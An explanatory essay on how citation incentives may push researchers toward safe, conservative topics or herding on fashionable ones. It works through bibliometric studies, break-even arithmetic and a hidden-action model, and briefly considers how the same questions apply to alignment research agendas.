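# Conservative topic choice and herding on fashionable topics under citation incentives

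## Two ways citations can distort the choice of topic

Researchers in most fields decide what to study. After finishing a project, a researcher can extend it, which will almost certainly produce another paper. They could also take up a question that nobody has tried, which may come to nothing, or move to a fashionable topic. The choice depends on curiosity, skill and how employers and funders will judge the result. Many employers and funders look at citations, the number of times later papers refer to a researcher's work. *Citation incentives* are the rewards in jobs, grants and standing that depend on that number.

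Critics say that citation incentives keep researchers on established questions, because untried ones often fail. They also say that these incentives make researchers rush to fashionable topics. The two criticisms are in some tension, since the first is that researchers change topics too little and the second is that they change too readily. Both can be true, but evidence for one does not support the other.

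### How citations enter hiring, promotion and grants

Before 1963, scientists could not look up how often a colleague had been cited. That year Eugene Garfield published the first Science Citation Index, which listed citations under the cited author's name. For technical reasons it covered only some journals, and for most of the decade it had a gap for 1962 and 1963, so two equally cited scientists could look quite different to a hiring committee. *Measuring Science* (Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2024) uses these gaps to estimate how visible citations affected careers. Among 27,315 scientists at American universities in 1969, those who ranked ten percentiles higher in visible citations worked in departments that ranked about 2.5 percentiles higher. For citations the index had missed, the difference was only 0.6 percentiles. Ranking ten percentiles higher in visible citations also made a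 National Science Foundation grant 19 percent more likely and raised the chance of promotion to full professor by 4.1 percentage points, while missed citations had no effect on promotion.

So citation counts changed careers, at least in American science in the 1960s. Some of the change was for the better, because the index helped overlooked but highly cited scientists move from low-ranked departments to stronger ones.

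Present-day evidence is more mixed. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, surveyed faculty at the world's ten highest-ranked universities and found that most respondents consider citations when they evaluate candidates. Langfeldt, Aksnes and Reymert (2021), in *Peer review for academic jobs and grants continues to be shaped by metrics*, asked economists, cardiologists and physicists in the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden how they review grant proposals and job candidates. A large majority called metrics highly or somewhat important, and reviewers with many highly cited papers relied on them more. But only about a fifth said that citation scores or journal rankings had influenced their answer when asked what makes the best research in their field.

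Written rules for promotion often don't mention citations. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries. Weighted by each country's number of researchers, about 27 percent of the policies name citations as a criterion, while 62 percent name the number of publications. Committees can consider criteria that the policies don't name, but *The use of metrics in academic recruitment* (2024) describes metrics mainly as a screening aid that supplements expert judgement of the candidates.

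The gap between 27 and 62 percent matters because some of the effects on topic choice that critics blame on citations may come from counting publications. A committee that counts papers gives candidates a reason to avoid projects that may yield none, even if it never looks at citations.

### Why the topic affects the count

Citations depend on a paper's topic as well as its quality, so rewarding researchers for citations can influence what they choose to study. The topic affects their chance of producing a paper at all, how many people might cite it, and how soon they do.

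Some research projects are much more likely than others to produce a publishable result. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, give the example of a Cochrane review, which pools the results of existing studies of a medical treatment. The work is demanding and useful, and a competent team knows before it starts that it will finish and publish. A team trying to make an unproven kind of drug work can't know this, and a failed project usually leaves no paper to cite.

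Audience size is easier to measure. In *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications*, Sjögårde and Didegah (2021) sorted papers from 2015 in eight disciplines into more than 4,000 narrow topics and counted the papers' citations up to March 2021. They measured growth as a topic's average yearly output in 2016–2018 divided by its average in 2013–2015. Among papers with more than three citations, a growth ratio of 2 rather than 1 was associated with roughly 2.5 to 13 extra citations for a paper in the middle of the range, depending on the discipline. The odds of getting more than three citations were also 1.7 to 3 times as high. These figures account for differences in journal, number of authors and length of the reference list.

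Part of the explanation may simply be that a growing topic produces more and more reference lists, and the earlier papers share the citations in them. Excellent papers may also have set off the growth, and Sjögårde and Didegah could not tell how much of the advantage reflects quality. They also left out conference papers, which limits the study's relevance to machine learning, where conferences are the main place to publish.

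Cit ​incentives can also distort topic choice because some work takes longer to be cited. A *citation window* is the number of years after publication in which an evaluator counts citations, and a short one favours work that people can use at once. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers (2021), in *Funding Risky Research*, describe a study of papers that drew on unusual combinations of earlier work. The most novel papers were less likely than others to be in the most-cited 1 percent for the first three years, but nearly twice as likely fifteen years after publication. A committee with a three-year window would therefore have undervalued them. *Metrics Over Merit* (2025) argues that researchers anticipate this and move to subfields where citations arrive fast, though it offers no data on how many do.

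### Playing safe

Some invented numbers help to separate ideas that people often lump together as "avoiding risk". Suppose a safe project has a 90 percent chance of publication, and the paper would draw 20 citations. A risky project would draw 50, but has only a 30 percent chance. If failure earns nothing, the *expected value* of each project, meaning its average over many tries, is

safe: 0.9 × 20 = 18 citations

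risky: 0.3 × 50 = 15 citations

A researcher need not be timid to pick the safe project here, because it has the higher expected reward. The *break-even success rate* is the chance of publication at which the risky project would have the same expected reward as the safe one. Here it is 18 ÷ 50, or 36 percent. Franzoni and colleagues compare this to figure skating, where women attempt fewer quadruple jumps than men, arguably because the scoring gives them too few extra points for landing one to make up for the chance of a fall.

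If the risky project's chance of success rises to 40 percent, its expected value is 20 citations, which is higher than the safe project's. But its *variance*, the spread of possible outcomes around the average, is also much larger, with a standard deviation of about 24 citations compared with 6 for the safe project. *Risk aversion* means accepting a lower average in return for a narrower spread. A junior researcher whose contract ends next year may have good reason to be risk-averse, since the risky project leaves a 60 percent chance of having nothing to show, compared with 10 percent for the safe one.

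*Risky research* is work with a higher chance of yielding nothing publishable and a higher payoff if it succeeds. *Conservative topic choice* means choosing a question close to what is already known, with a high chance of a publishable result. It can come from risk aversion or from comparing average payoffs, and a remedy for one might do little about the other. Real payoffs are harder to determine than these invented ones, but *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) found that in biomedical chemistry, rarer, riskier strategies earned more citations, with a wider spread.

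### Following others, and having too many

*Herding* is choosing a topic because others have chosen it. A doctoral student's own reading might point to topic B, but she sees two able classmates pick topic A, decides that they must know something, and picks A as well. A fourth student sees three people on A and does the same. Economists call this an *information cascade*, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. Many students may therefore end up on A because of what the first two happened to think.

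*Crowding*, by contrast, means that a topic has more researchers than would be best for the field as a whole, whatever brought them there. Suppose any one team has a 50 percent chance of solving problem A this year, independently of the others. A second team raises the chance that somebody solves it by 25 percentage points, to 75 percent. If problem B is equally valuable, has nobody working on it and would give a lone team a 30 percent chance of success, the second team would do more good on B, so problem A is already crowded with two teams.

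Two teams that have never heard of each other can crowd a topic without herding, for example because both read the same funding call. Researchers can also herd into a topic that isn't crowded, copying one another's choice when the topic could still use twice as many people. A *fashionable topic* is one whose share of a field's papers and attention is high or rising fast. It may have grown through herding, may be crowded, or may simply be the most promising topic available.

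Conservatism can keep researchers on a topic that herding would lead them to leave. A conservative researcher might spend thirty years refining one technique in a shrinking subfield, while a researcher who herds might drop that technique to join a boom. If conservatism dominated a field, old topics would keep their share of the papers from year to year, whereas strong herding would make the shares change abruptly.

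Sorting topics by age and by crowding shows why old topics are not necessarily safe or new ones necessarily risky.

| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| **Old topic** | Safe if the methods are routine; risky if colleagues have written the idea off | One more variation on a method that too many groups already vary; usually safe |
| **New topic** | No tools, no data, no specialist reviewers; usually risky | A recent breakthrough with more groups than useful follow-ups; often safe for those who join |

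James Allison's cancer research was on an old and uncrowded topic, and persisting with it was a gamble. As Franzoni and Stephan tell it, Allison had worked for years on antibodies that block CTLA-4, a molecule that damps the immune response. Cancer vaccines, a rival way of turning the immune system on tumours, had shown very little effect, and other antibodies had caused serious harm. Clinicians grew sceptical and drug companies lost interest. Allison carried on with a small biotechnology firm. Regulators approved the resulting drug in 2011, and he shared the Nobel Prize in 2018.

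The new and crowded case matters more for what follows, because both complaints about citations apply to it. The first person to work on a new topic has to build the tools, persuade reviewers who have no standard to judge by, and wait for readers. The hundredth finds software, datasets, an accepted way to run the experiment, reviewers who have written similar papers, and many authors who will need something to cite. Although the topic is still new to the field, the hundredth person's project is a small variation on what others have done and has a high chance of producing a publishable result, so it is a conservative choice in the sense above.

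However, Sjögårde and Didegah measured growth largely after each paper appeared, so the citation advantage they found goes to people who publish while a topic is still growing. The hundredth person to enter a topic is early if it will draw ten thousand and late if it peaks at a hundred and twenty, and has no sure way of knowing which at the time.

### Alignment research, and three questions

*Alignment research* is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. It includes many *research agendas*, which are lines of work that each have a shared problem, a method and an account of how the work would help. They range from tests for dangerous behaviour to mathematical theories of what an agent is.

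One of the agendas is *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents it as a way to gain greater assurance about how AI systems will behave, but says that many problems must be solved before most of the practical benefits can be realised. The field also had its own boom after 2023, around a tool called the sparse autoencoder.

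Alignment researchers often work outside universities, so academic promotion rules affect many of them only indirectly, but they still count citations. MATS, a fellowship that trains people for the field, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several small non-profits among the employers of its alumni. Its call for summer 2026 applicants advertised more than 150 papers and 7,800 citations. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an analysis of its own selection process, recommends that reviewers keep scoring applicants' publication records, but warns that publication is a narrow measure of what fellows achieve. The same analysis illustrates the citation window. Fellows from one early cohort average about 42 citations each and those from the latest cohort about 2, but the latest had had only about six months to publish.

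None of this shows that alignment researchers choose badly. To show that citations distort their choices, one would need to answer three separate questions.

We can measure whether attention is concentrated by counting papers, people or money by topic, but the counts depend on how each topic is defined. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that some people use "mechanistic interpretability" for one community, and others for a much wider body of work that includes earlier research on language and vision models. The wider definition can make the topic look far larger even if no one has changed what they work on.

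Whether research is too concentrated on a topic depends on how much one more researcher would add there compared with elsewhere. The number of researchers alone cannot settle this, because an important problem on which people are making progress ought to attract many of them. A *neglected problem* is one where an additional researcher would add more than on the popular problems, given its importance and how tractable it is. Many problems have few researchers because they are unimportant or hopeless, and those are not neglected in this sense.

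Researchers might crowd into a topic for reasons other than citations, such as the salaries, good tools released by a famous laboratory, or a sincere but mistaken belief that the method would work. Publication counts would look the same whatever the reason. Showing that citations were responsible would require a comparison, for instance between researchers whose careers depend heavily on citations and similar researchers whose careers depend on them less.

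## What risky research earns in citations

With invented citation counts of 20 for a safe paper and 50 for a risky one, the break-even success rate was 36 percent. Real citation counts are much closer, so a risky project must succeed far more often than that to be worth pursuing for citations. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (preprint 2013, *American Sociological Review* 2015), the sociologists Jacob Foster and James Evans and the geneticist Andrey Rzhetsky tried to work out how often it must succeed. They could count the citations to safe and risky papers but couldn't see the projects that never became papers, so their conclusion depends heavily on what one assumes about those projects.

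### Five ways to add to a network of chemicals

Foster and colleagues used chemicals to define "close to what is already known" in a way that a computer could apply to millions of papers. MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical articles, lists the chemicals that each article deals with. The team built a network from about 6.5 million abstracts from 1934 to 2008 that listed at least two chemicals. Each chemical is a point, and two chemicals are linked once an article has listed both. The network grows year by year, so the team could compare each article with the links from earlier ones. By 2008 it held 181,078 chemicals and about 85 million links.

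Chemicals that often appear together form clusters, which roughly correspond to subfields. An article can then add to the network in five ways:

- A *jump* brings in a chemical that the network does not yet contain.
- A *new consolidation* links two known chemicals from the same cluster for the first time.
- A *new bridge* links two known chemicals from different clusters for the first time.
- A *repeat consolidation* returns to an existing link within a cluster.
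- A *repeat bridge* returns to an existing link between clusters.

For example, a 2007 article showed that a small protein fragment protects nerve cells against kainic acid, a neurotoxin. Both substances already belonged to the same neurobiology cluster, but no earlier article had linked them, so the link was a new consolidation.

In the preprint, 85.8 percent of the links in articles published between 1983 and 2008 repeated known ones, 12.4 percent were new bridges or new consolidations, and 1.8 percent were jumps. For the journal version, UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) gives the same ratio of repeated to new links, about six to one, and PsyPost's *Pressure to publish or perish may discourage innovative research, UCLA study suggests* (2015) gives the same database size.

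The 85.8 percent figure does not measure the share of biomedical research that lacks originality. Once any article has listed a drug and a hormone together, every later article that lists both counts as a repeat, even if it is the first to show that the drug works. The method also links chemicals that appear in the same article even when they have little to do with each other.

The 85.8 percent figure is the share of repeats among published links, not among all the links scientists tried. Suppose scientists try 80 repeats and 20 new links, and that 90 percent of the repeats but only 60 percent of the new links are published. The journals then contain 72 repeats and 12 new links, so the share of repeats rises from 80 percent of attempts to 86 percent of published links. Foster and colleagues say that risky strategies look rarer than they are because more of them fail and go unpublished.

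The mix of strategies hardly changed between 1983 and 2008, although the number of possible but untried links for every known one rose from 22 to 188. The team took the stable mix as a sign that scientists were not responding to new opportunities. They also fitted a simple model in which an imaginary scientist picks at random among the available links, with a preference for some types over others. To reproduce the real counts, they had to make this scientist's preference for repeating known links increasingly strong.

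The growing number of untried links is weaker evidence than it looks, because a count of pairs can't show whether scientists missed any worth studying. The number of possible pairs rises with roughly the square of the number of chemicals, so 181,078 chemicals make about 16 billion pairs. Most are probably pointless to study, and there is no reason to expect the number of laboratories to grow nearly as fast. Foster and colleagues accept that scientists might reliably discard an overwhelming majority of pairs without an experiment, but still think that good ones went untried, and they may be right.

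### Rarer strategies, more citations

The team then tested whether papers using rarer strategies receive more citations. They matched about two-thirds of the articles to citation records and, for those published from 1983 to 2002, counted citations in the three years after publication. They averaged these counts for each strategy in each year and compared the resulting 100 averages with the rarity of the strategy. Papers using a strategy that scientists were ten times less likely to choose received 2.26 more citations on average.

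Rarity explained 29 percent of the variation among these averages. Rarity and year of publication together explained 76 percent, since later papers attracted more citations. Each average covers many papers, so the percentages give very little indication of how well strategy predicts a single paper's citations.

Rare strategies also had a wider spread of citations around the average. Foster and colleagues concluded that risky papers attract little notice more often than conservative ones do, but attract more when they succeed. The higher averages fit the claim about successes. The wider spread alone doesn't show that risky papers go unnoticed more often, because a few very highly cited papers would be enough to widen it. Testing that claim requires looking separately at the least-cited papers, as a later study of novel papers did.

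### The break-even sum

To compare whole projects, Foster and colleagues sorted articles into three kinds. A *repeat* project contains only known links, a *new* project contains at least one new link but no new chemical, and a *jump* project contains at least one new chemical. Published repeat projects averaged 8.38 citations, new projects 11.00 and jump projects 12.90.

If *p* is the chance of publication, a risky project breaks even when its expected citations equal those of a repeat project:

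p(new) × 11.00 = p(repeat) × 8.38, so p(new) = 0.76 × p(repeat)

p(jump) × 12.90 = p(repeat) × 8.38, so p(jump) = 0.65 × p(repeat)

A new project therefore has to succeed at least 76 percent as often as a repeat project, and a jump at least 65 percent as often. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that real projects succeed that often, and concluded that a scientist who wants the most citations should very probably stick to repeat projects.

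The preprint's abstract says the extra reward is too small to compensate for the extra risk. "Risk" here means the chance of publishing nothing, though a reader could easily take it to mean variance. The calculation uses only averages, so it describes a *risk-neutral* researcher, who cares about the average payoff and is indifferent to the spread around it. It does not show that a wide spread of outcomes makes risky work a bad choice.

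The conclusion also depends on a guess about failures that nobody observed. If researchers maximised citations and knew their odds, they would take on new projects and jumps until the next one could be expected to earn no more citations than a repeat. The last new projects and jumps they took on would then succeed at 76 and 65 percent of the rate for repeats, respectively, and the published record could look just as it does. Ruling this out requires knowing how often such projects fail, which isn't obvious. For example, a chemist who makes a slight variant of a known drug may introduce a new chemical, which counts as a "jump", by a routine procedure.

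### Adding risk aversion

Turning these ratios into success rates requires an assumption about how often safe projects are published. If 90 percent of them are, a repeat project yields 0.9 × 8.38 = 7.54 expected citations. A jump yields the same number if it succeeds 58 percent of the time (7.54 ÷ 12.90).

A researcher who is risk-averse would demand better odds. Economists usually represent risk aversion with a *utility function*, which converts a reward into how much the person values it, and in which each further unit of reward adds less than the one before. The square root is a simple example: going from 0 to 9 citations is worth as much as going from 9 to 36. If every published paper drew exactly the average for its kind, the sum would become:

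safe: 0.9 × √8.38 = 2.61

jump: p × √12.90 = p × 3.59

break-even: p = 2.61 ÷ 3.59 = 0.73

| Project | Average citations once published | Break-even rate, risk-neutral | Break-even rate, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 90% (assumed) | 90% (assumed) |
| New | 11.00 | 69% | 79% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 58% | 73% |

The 73 percent figure doesn't account for how much citations vary among published papers. If citations vary more for jumps than for repeats, relative to their averages, the true figure is higher. Nobody has shown that scientists value citations by their square root, so the table only illustrates the size of the effect.

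Risk aversion affects the decision when a jump has a 65 percent chance of success. A risk-neutral researcher would take it and a risk-averse one would not, though more job security might change the second researcher's mind. At a 40 percent chance, both would turn it down, and job security would not help because the project loses on average.

Publishable failures and longer projects could each move the threshold further than risk aversion does. Foster and colleagues treat failure as worth nothing, but a team can sometimes publish what it found instead of what it was looking for. If half of all failed jumps still yielded an ordinary repeat paper, the risk-neutral break-even rate would fall from 58 to 38 percent. Risky projects may also take longer. If a jump took 1.5 times as long as a repeat project, and researchers cared about citations per year, it would have to succeed 88 percent of the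 time. Both the half and the 1.5 are invented figures. With a range from 38 to 88 percent, it is hard to say from citation averages alone whether a typical jump is worth making for the citations.

### Gambling for a prize

If repeat projects are the best way to collect citations, it is unclear why some scientists do anything else. Foster and colleagues suggest that some gamble for extraordinary recognition, which ordinary citation counts don't measure. To test this, they gathered 241,176 articles by 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry, published up to thirty years before each award.

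The winners' articles contained more jumps and more new consolidations than the literature as a whole. So did the most highly cited articles and those by winners of any of twelve elite prizes, including the Nobel Prizes. The differences are small in absolute terms but large relative to how rare these strategies are. The real differences for prizewinners may be larger, since any article the team wrongly credited to a prizewinner was probably by a more typical scientist.

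This fits the idea of a gamble, but doesn't show that anyone took it because they hoped for a prize. The winners may have been curious, or had enough funding to keep going after failures. More importantly, the comparison includes only people who won. To know whether the gamble is a good one, we would also have to follow equally adventurous scientists who won nothing, including those who left research. Foster and colleagues leave open whether high achievers start more risky projects, have better foresight, or are luckier.

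### New combinations and slow recognition

The three-year citation window is another weakness of the break-even calculation. If risky papers take longer to be cited, 12.90 understates the citations a jump eventually brings. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) followed for fifteen years 661,643 research articles published in 2001, across all disciplines in the Web of Science.

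Their measure of novelty uses journals rather than chemicals. They looked for pairs of journals in each article's reference list that had not appeared together in any earlier reference list since 1980. A new pair counts for more if other papers seldom cite the two journals alongside the same third journals. The article's novelty score is the sum over its new pairs.

One of their examples is a 2001 paper on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Doctors had prescribed it widely without knowing how it worked. Peter Klein and colleagues showed that it blocks an enzyme involved in switching genes off, which also suggested a use against cancer. Their paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of the pairs were new, including *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, enough to put the paper in the top 1 percent of its field for novelty.

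About 89 percent of papers had no new pairs, and Wang and colleagues called only the top 1 percent in each field *highly novel*. They compared these highly novel papers with those that had no new pairs, allowing for differences in field, number of authors, international collaboration and length of the reference list.

Highly novel papers had 18 percent higher odds of landing in the most-cited tenth of the field, as opposed to the middle 80 percent, and 15 percent higher odds of landing in the least-cited tenth. Foster and colleagues had supposed that risky papers more often end up with few citations, and this was true of highly novel ones. Papers with more modest novelty scores were slightly more likely to reach the top tenth and no more likely to fall into the bottom tenth.

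Highly novel papers had a larger advantage at the very top. Their odds of reaching the most-cited 1 percent within fifteen years were 57 percent higher, less than the near-doubling that Franzoni and colleagues cite. Their chance was roughly 1.5 in 100 instead of 1 in 100, so nearly all highly novel papers still don't reach that group.

Average citations rose much less. The estimates imply that a highly novel paper drew about 16 percent more citations over fifteen years than a comparable paper with no new pairs. If ordinary projects reach publication 90 percent of the time, a highly novel one would have to do so about 78 percent of the time to break even, a higher threshold than the chemistry data gave. The two studies define novelty differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a longer window clearly doesn't guarantee a low threshold. For a researcher who cares only about producing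 a paper in the top 1 percent, the required success rate drops to just under 60 percent. Whether novelty is worth the risk therefore depends a good deal on whether employers reward average citations or rare, highly cited papers.

Whether novel papers appear to earn more citations also depends on when the citations are counted. After the slow start that Franzoni and colleagues describe, highly novel papers pulled ahead from the fourth year, and the gap kept growing. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to show a clear advantage. Bibliometricians call this pattern *delayed recognition*.

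Much of the eventual success of highly novel papers came from outside their own field. Their odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields were 95 percent higher than those of other papers. Within their own field, they were less likely than other papers to be among the most cited for the first seven years, and no more likely even after fifteen. An American assistant professor usually faces a tenure decision within about seven years, and the judges are mostly people from the same field.

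Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors about 17 percent lower than those of comparable papers. A journal's *impact factor* is the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in the current year. An editor who wants to raise it has a reason to reject papers that won't be widely cited until their fifth year. Wang and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation for the gap, along with conservative reviewers and authors who never submit their unusual work to high-impact journals. Publication in lower-ranked journals doesn't fully explain the delay in citations, since novel papers in top journals were also slow to gain them.

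Wang and colleagues point out that neither poor quality nor high quality alone would explain both the novel papers' slow start and their later success. They had no independent measure of quality, so they couldn't rule out a more complicated mixture of the two.

The team counted a new pair of journals only if another paper cited the same two journals together within the next three years. This removed combinations that nobody took up, which might seem to favour novelty, but the results held when the team dropped the condition. They were less stable outside the sciences. The wider spread did not hold up in the social sciences, and in the arts and humanities neither did the early disadvantage or the lower impact factors.

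As in the chemistry study, the data include only published papers. Fifteen years of citations give a fuller picture of how risky papers fare, but they cannot be used to estimate how many risky projects ended without a paper.

### Mostly familiar, with something unusual

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) studied 17.9 million papers. Their findings do not support departing as far as possible from familiar ground, though the results above might suggest it. They too looked at pairs of journals in reference lists, but measured whether each pair was more or less common than expected by chance. They estimated the expected frequency by shuffling citations among papers while keeping the number of citations that each paper gave and received the same.

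They then described each paper by two numbers. The median value of its pairs shows how conventional most of its sources are, and the 10th-percentile value, counting from the most unusual pair, shows whether it contains anything unusual. A "hit" was a paper in the most-cited 5 percent after eight years, so average papers would produce 5 hits in 100.

| Hits per 100 papers | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
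|---|---|---|
| **More conventional half** | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| **Less conventional half** | 5.33 | 2.05 |

Papers with a very conventional core and some unusual pairs had the highest hit rate, nearly twice the background rate. Papers with unusual pairs but no such core were about average. The two features seem to work independently, since unusual pairs add about 3.3 hits per 100 papers whether or not the core is conventional, and a conventional core adds about 3.8 with or without unusual pairs.

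Even the less conventional half was still fairly conventional, since fewer than 4 percent of papers drew mainly on pairs that were rarer than chance. Uzzi and colleagues suggest that successful papers benefit from being in the mainstream of current research and doing something distinctive there. The conventional core may attract readers, and the unusual element may give them a reason to cite that paper rather than similar ones. Another possible explanation is that people who know a field thoroughly write better papers and are better at spotting what the field lacks.

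Citation success and novelty therefore overlap but are not the same. Bhattacharya and Packalen similarly find that measures of novelty correlate with scientific impact but are distinct from it.

### Changing topics over a career

One paper's success may not show whether switching topics is good for a researcher's career, and studies of topic switching contradict each other. Yang, Ke and colleagues list several on each side in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, first posted in 2023 and since revised. One of those that found a penalty, published by Hill and colleagues in 2025, measured how far scientists moved from one paper to the next.

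Yang and colleagues think part of the confusion comes from mixing up how often researchers move to new topics with how far they move. They measured the two separately in three sets of papers covering physics, chemistry and biomedicine. In the physics data, they counted a paper as a move if it covered at least one area absent from the author's previous five papers. They based the distance of the move on how often other papers combine the topics involved.

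The scientists who did best were "conservative adventurers", who switched topics often but stayed close to their earlier work. They went on to earn up to 19 percent more citations per paper than others. Yang and colleagues also found that past success explains some of the apparent penalties for switching. Scientists who have already been successful are less likely to switch, so switchers can look worse even if switching does no harm. After accounting for past success, the researchers no longer found a negative relationship between frequent switching and later citations in their data.

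The study compared each scientist's earlier choices with the citations to later papers, which is better than comparing both over the same years. It also looked at people whose behaviour changed sharply in mid-career and found gains for those who became conservative adventurers, though something else, such as their job or collaborators, could have changed at the same time. The study includes only scientists with at least ten papers, so it would leave out someone who made one long leap, published nothing for four years and lost their position. That omission matters for judging whether long leaps are dangerous.

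Like the result from reference lists, this one suggests that citations reward modest departures from familiar work. It doesn't follow that science as a whole would progress fastest if everyone made them.

### Good for careers, slow for science?

Rzhetsky, Evans and Jacob Foster took up that problem with the computer scientist Ian Foster in a second paper from 2015, *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*. They again treated knowledge as a network of molecules. This time they imagined science as a series of experiments, each testing one possible link, and asked how many experiments it takes to uncover the network.

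Researchers tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer and compared the most efficient with what biomedical scientists had done over about thirty years. According to UChicago Medicine, scientists concentrated more on central, well-studied molecules and their near neighbours as a field matured, while the efficient strategies became riskier over time and involved more distant connections.

Experiments on a field's central molecules reveal less as the field matures. Suppose that in a young field an experiment on two central molecules has a 60 percent chance of revealing something new, and one on two distant molecules has a 15 percent chance. It makes sense to start at the centre. After thirty years most of the central links are known, and another experiment there might have a 5 percent chance. The distant pair, still at 15 percent, is now the better choice. Rzhetsky and colleagues conclude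 that staying near the centre probably serves scientists' careers but slows discovery, especially in mature fields. They also found that publishing more failed experiments would speed discovery, since other teams could then avoid repeating them.

Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices and was not involved in the study, called the analysis impressive in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015) and did not dispute the recommendations. But the study is observational, and he thought it remained to be shown that scientists choose conservative experiments because of policy. Their choice could instead be "a rational choice made in a scientific context".

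This objection has considerable merit. A protein may be central to the network because it plays a part in many diseases, in which case another experiment on it could be worth more than discovering a link between two obscure molecules. Scientists also know things that a network of names leaves out, such as which experiments are feasible and which published results they distrust. A researcher with a permanent job and no interest in citations might therefore choose the well-studied protein, and the resulting papers would look the same as those of a researcher who was afraid of losing a grant.

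The statistician John Ioannidis told Inside Science that innovation is not "an absolute value in science" and that synthesis and step-by-step progress may sometimes matter more. An experiment that confirms a known link adds nothing to the map in a network model, but doctors may need that experiment to decide whether to trust a treatment. Ioannidis did agree that the paper identified many real problems with incentives in biomedical research.

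Fanelli's objection is weaker against the finding that fields become *more* conservative as they mature. As Evans pointed out, diminishing returns should push a scientist interested only in discovery toward less conservative choices. To explain the trend without careers or funding, we would have to suppose that scientists keep finding enough of value around the same molecules, or that distant experiments are harder than the model allows. Both are possible, and we can't tell which is right from a network of published links.

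Drug developers show a similar habit under different rewards. *The clinical trials puzzle* models how they choose which proteins to target in clinical trials, and finds that they keep returning to proteins tested in earlier trials. Under the current pattern, they target only about 21 new proteins a year, and a single protein becomes the target of 175 drugs, or 17 percent of the total. Companies fund many of these trials and make their money from selling drugs, so citations are unlikely to be the main reason for this repetition. But a failed trial is very expensive, and a protein that others have already tested may seem safer.

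## Why researchers and grant panels avoid risk

Scientists largely decide among themselves whom to hire, publish and honour. The break-even calculation suggests that successful risky papers may earn too few citations to make up for the failures. If so, scientists could agree to reward those successes more generously. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, use a mathematical model to explain why they might not. In the model, rewards large enough to produce the best science would leave scientists worse off.

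### When failure looks like idleness

The model adapts the *hidden-action* problem from economics. An employer who can't see how hard an employee works can pay only for results, even though results also depend on luck. In science, the employer is the scientific community as a whole, which hands out jobs, grants and prestige. A head of department may know who works late, but scientists elsewhere see only a CV, which lists neither the hours worked nor the bold projects that failed.

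Each researcher in the model makes two choices:

- *Risk*, r, runs from 0 to 1. It is the chance that a project yields nothing publishable even if the researcher makes a full effort. A higher r also means a more valuable result, on average, if the project works.
- *Effort*, e, also runs from 0 to 1. More effort improves the odds of a good result but has a personal cost, c(e), which rises ever more steeply.

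The project produces a result of scientific value v, which is zero if there is nothing to publish. The community sees only v and gives a reward w(v). A risk-averse utility function u converts the reward into how much the researcher values it. The researcher's payoff is then

payoff = average of u(w(v)) − c(e)

where the average covers all the results that the chosen risk and effort could produce. Researchers in the model don't mind scientific risk for its own sake. They mind uncertainty about their livelihoods.

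If the community could see effort, it would give everyone who worked hard the same reward, whatever their results. Researchers would then have nothing to lose from a risky project and could choose whatever level of risk is best for science. Gross and Bergstrom show that this works even if nobody else can see how risky the project was.

When effort is hidden, a guaranteed reward gives researchers no reason to work, so the community has to give larger rewards to researchers who publish than to those who don't. But it can't tell whether a researcher with nothing to publish took a bold risk that failed or was idle, so it withholds the same reward from both. It could restore the incentive to take risks by rewarding major discoveries far more than minor ones, but rewards would then be very uneven, which risk-averse researchers dislike. The resulting compromise leaves less risk-taking than would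 be best for science.

### A numerical example

In Gross and Bergstrom's example, the chance of publication is e(1 − r) and the average value of a published result is r. The expected scientific output of each researcher is therefore

output = e × r × (1 − r)

This is highest, at 0.25, when effort is full and r = ½. Effort e lowers a researcher's utility by 0.1e², a reward raises it by the square root of the reward, and the total reward available equals total output.

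If the community could see effort and risk, it would require full effort at r = ½ and pay everyone 0.25. Each researcher's payoff would be √0.25 − 0.1 = 0.4.

Now suppose that it sees only results. If it paid the same for every publication, however important, researchers would do best by choosing r = 0. Such projects never fail if the researcher works hard, but in this example their results are worthless. If it paid researchers what their results were worth, the average utility of the reward would be proportional to (1 − r)√r. Researchers would then choose r = ⅓, where this is highest, and output would be 0.22. They would still take too little risk, because they give extra weight to avoiding a bad outcome.

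The reward scheme that researchers like best lowers output further, to about 0.203, nearly a fifth below the maximum. Researchers take less risk and put in less effort under this scheme.

Gross and Bergstrom compare this self-governing community with an outside planner who cares most about scientific output. The planner could reach the full 0.25 by moving rewards from modest results to great ones. The researchers would be worse off than under their own scheme, because half of them would do what the planner wanted and still have nothing to publish. Gross and Bergstrom doubt that such a planner could exist in practice, since the planner would have to ask scientists which discoveries matter.

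The argument doesn't depend on citations. Even if the community judged value by reading every paper closely, it wouldn't know who had worked hard and failed. If the model is right, replacing citation counts with expert judgement of results would not by itself make researchers bolder. Citation counts may still make them more cautious, for instance when citations are counted over only a short period.

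Gross and Bergstrom prove their result only for the case in which effort affects just the chance of publication. For the case in which effort also improves the quality of what is published, a second numerical example shows the same pattern, but they can't rule out exceptions. They also assume that all researchers are identical and that each attempts a single project. Real researchers can combine safe and risky projects, and can often rescue something publishable from a failure. Colleagues can also judge a person's ability partly from a long record. The model therefore probably describes someone looking for a first permanent job better than an established professor.

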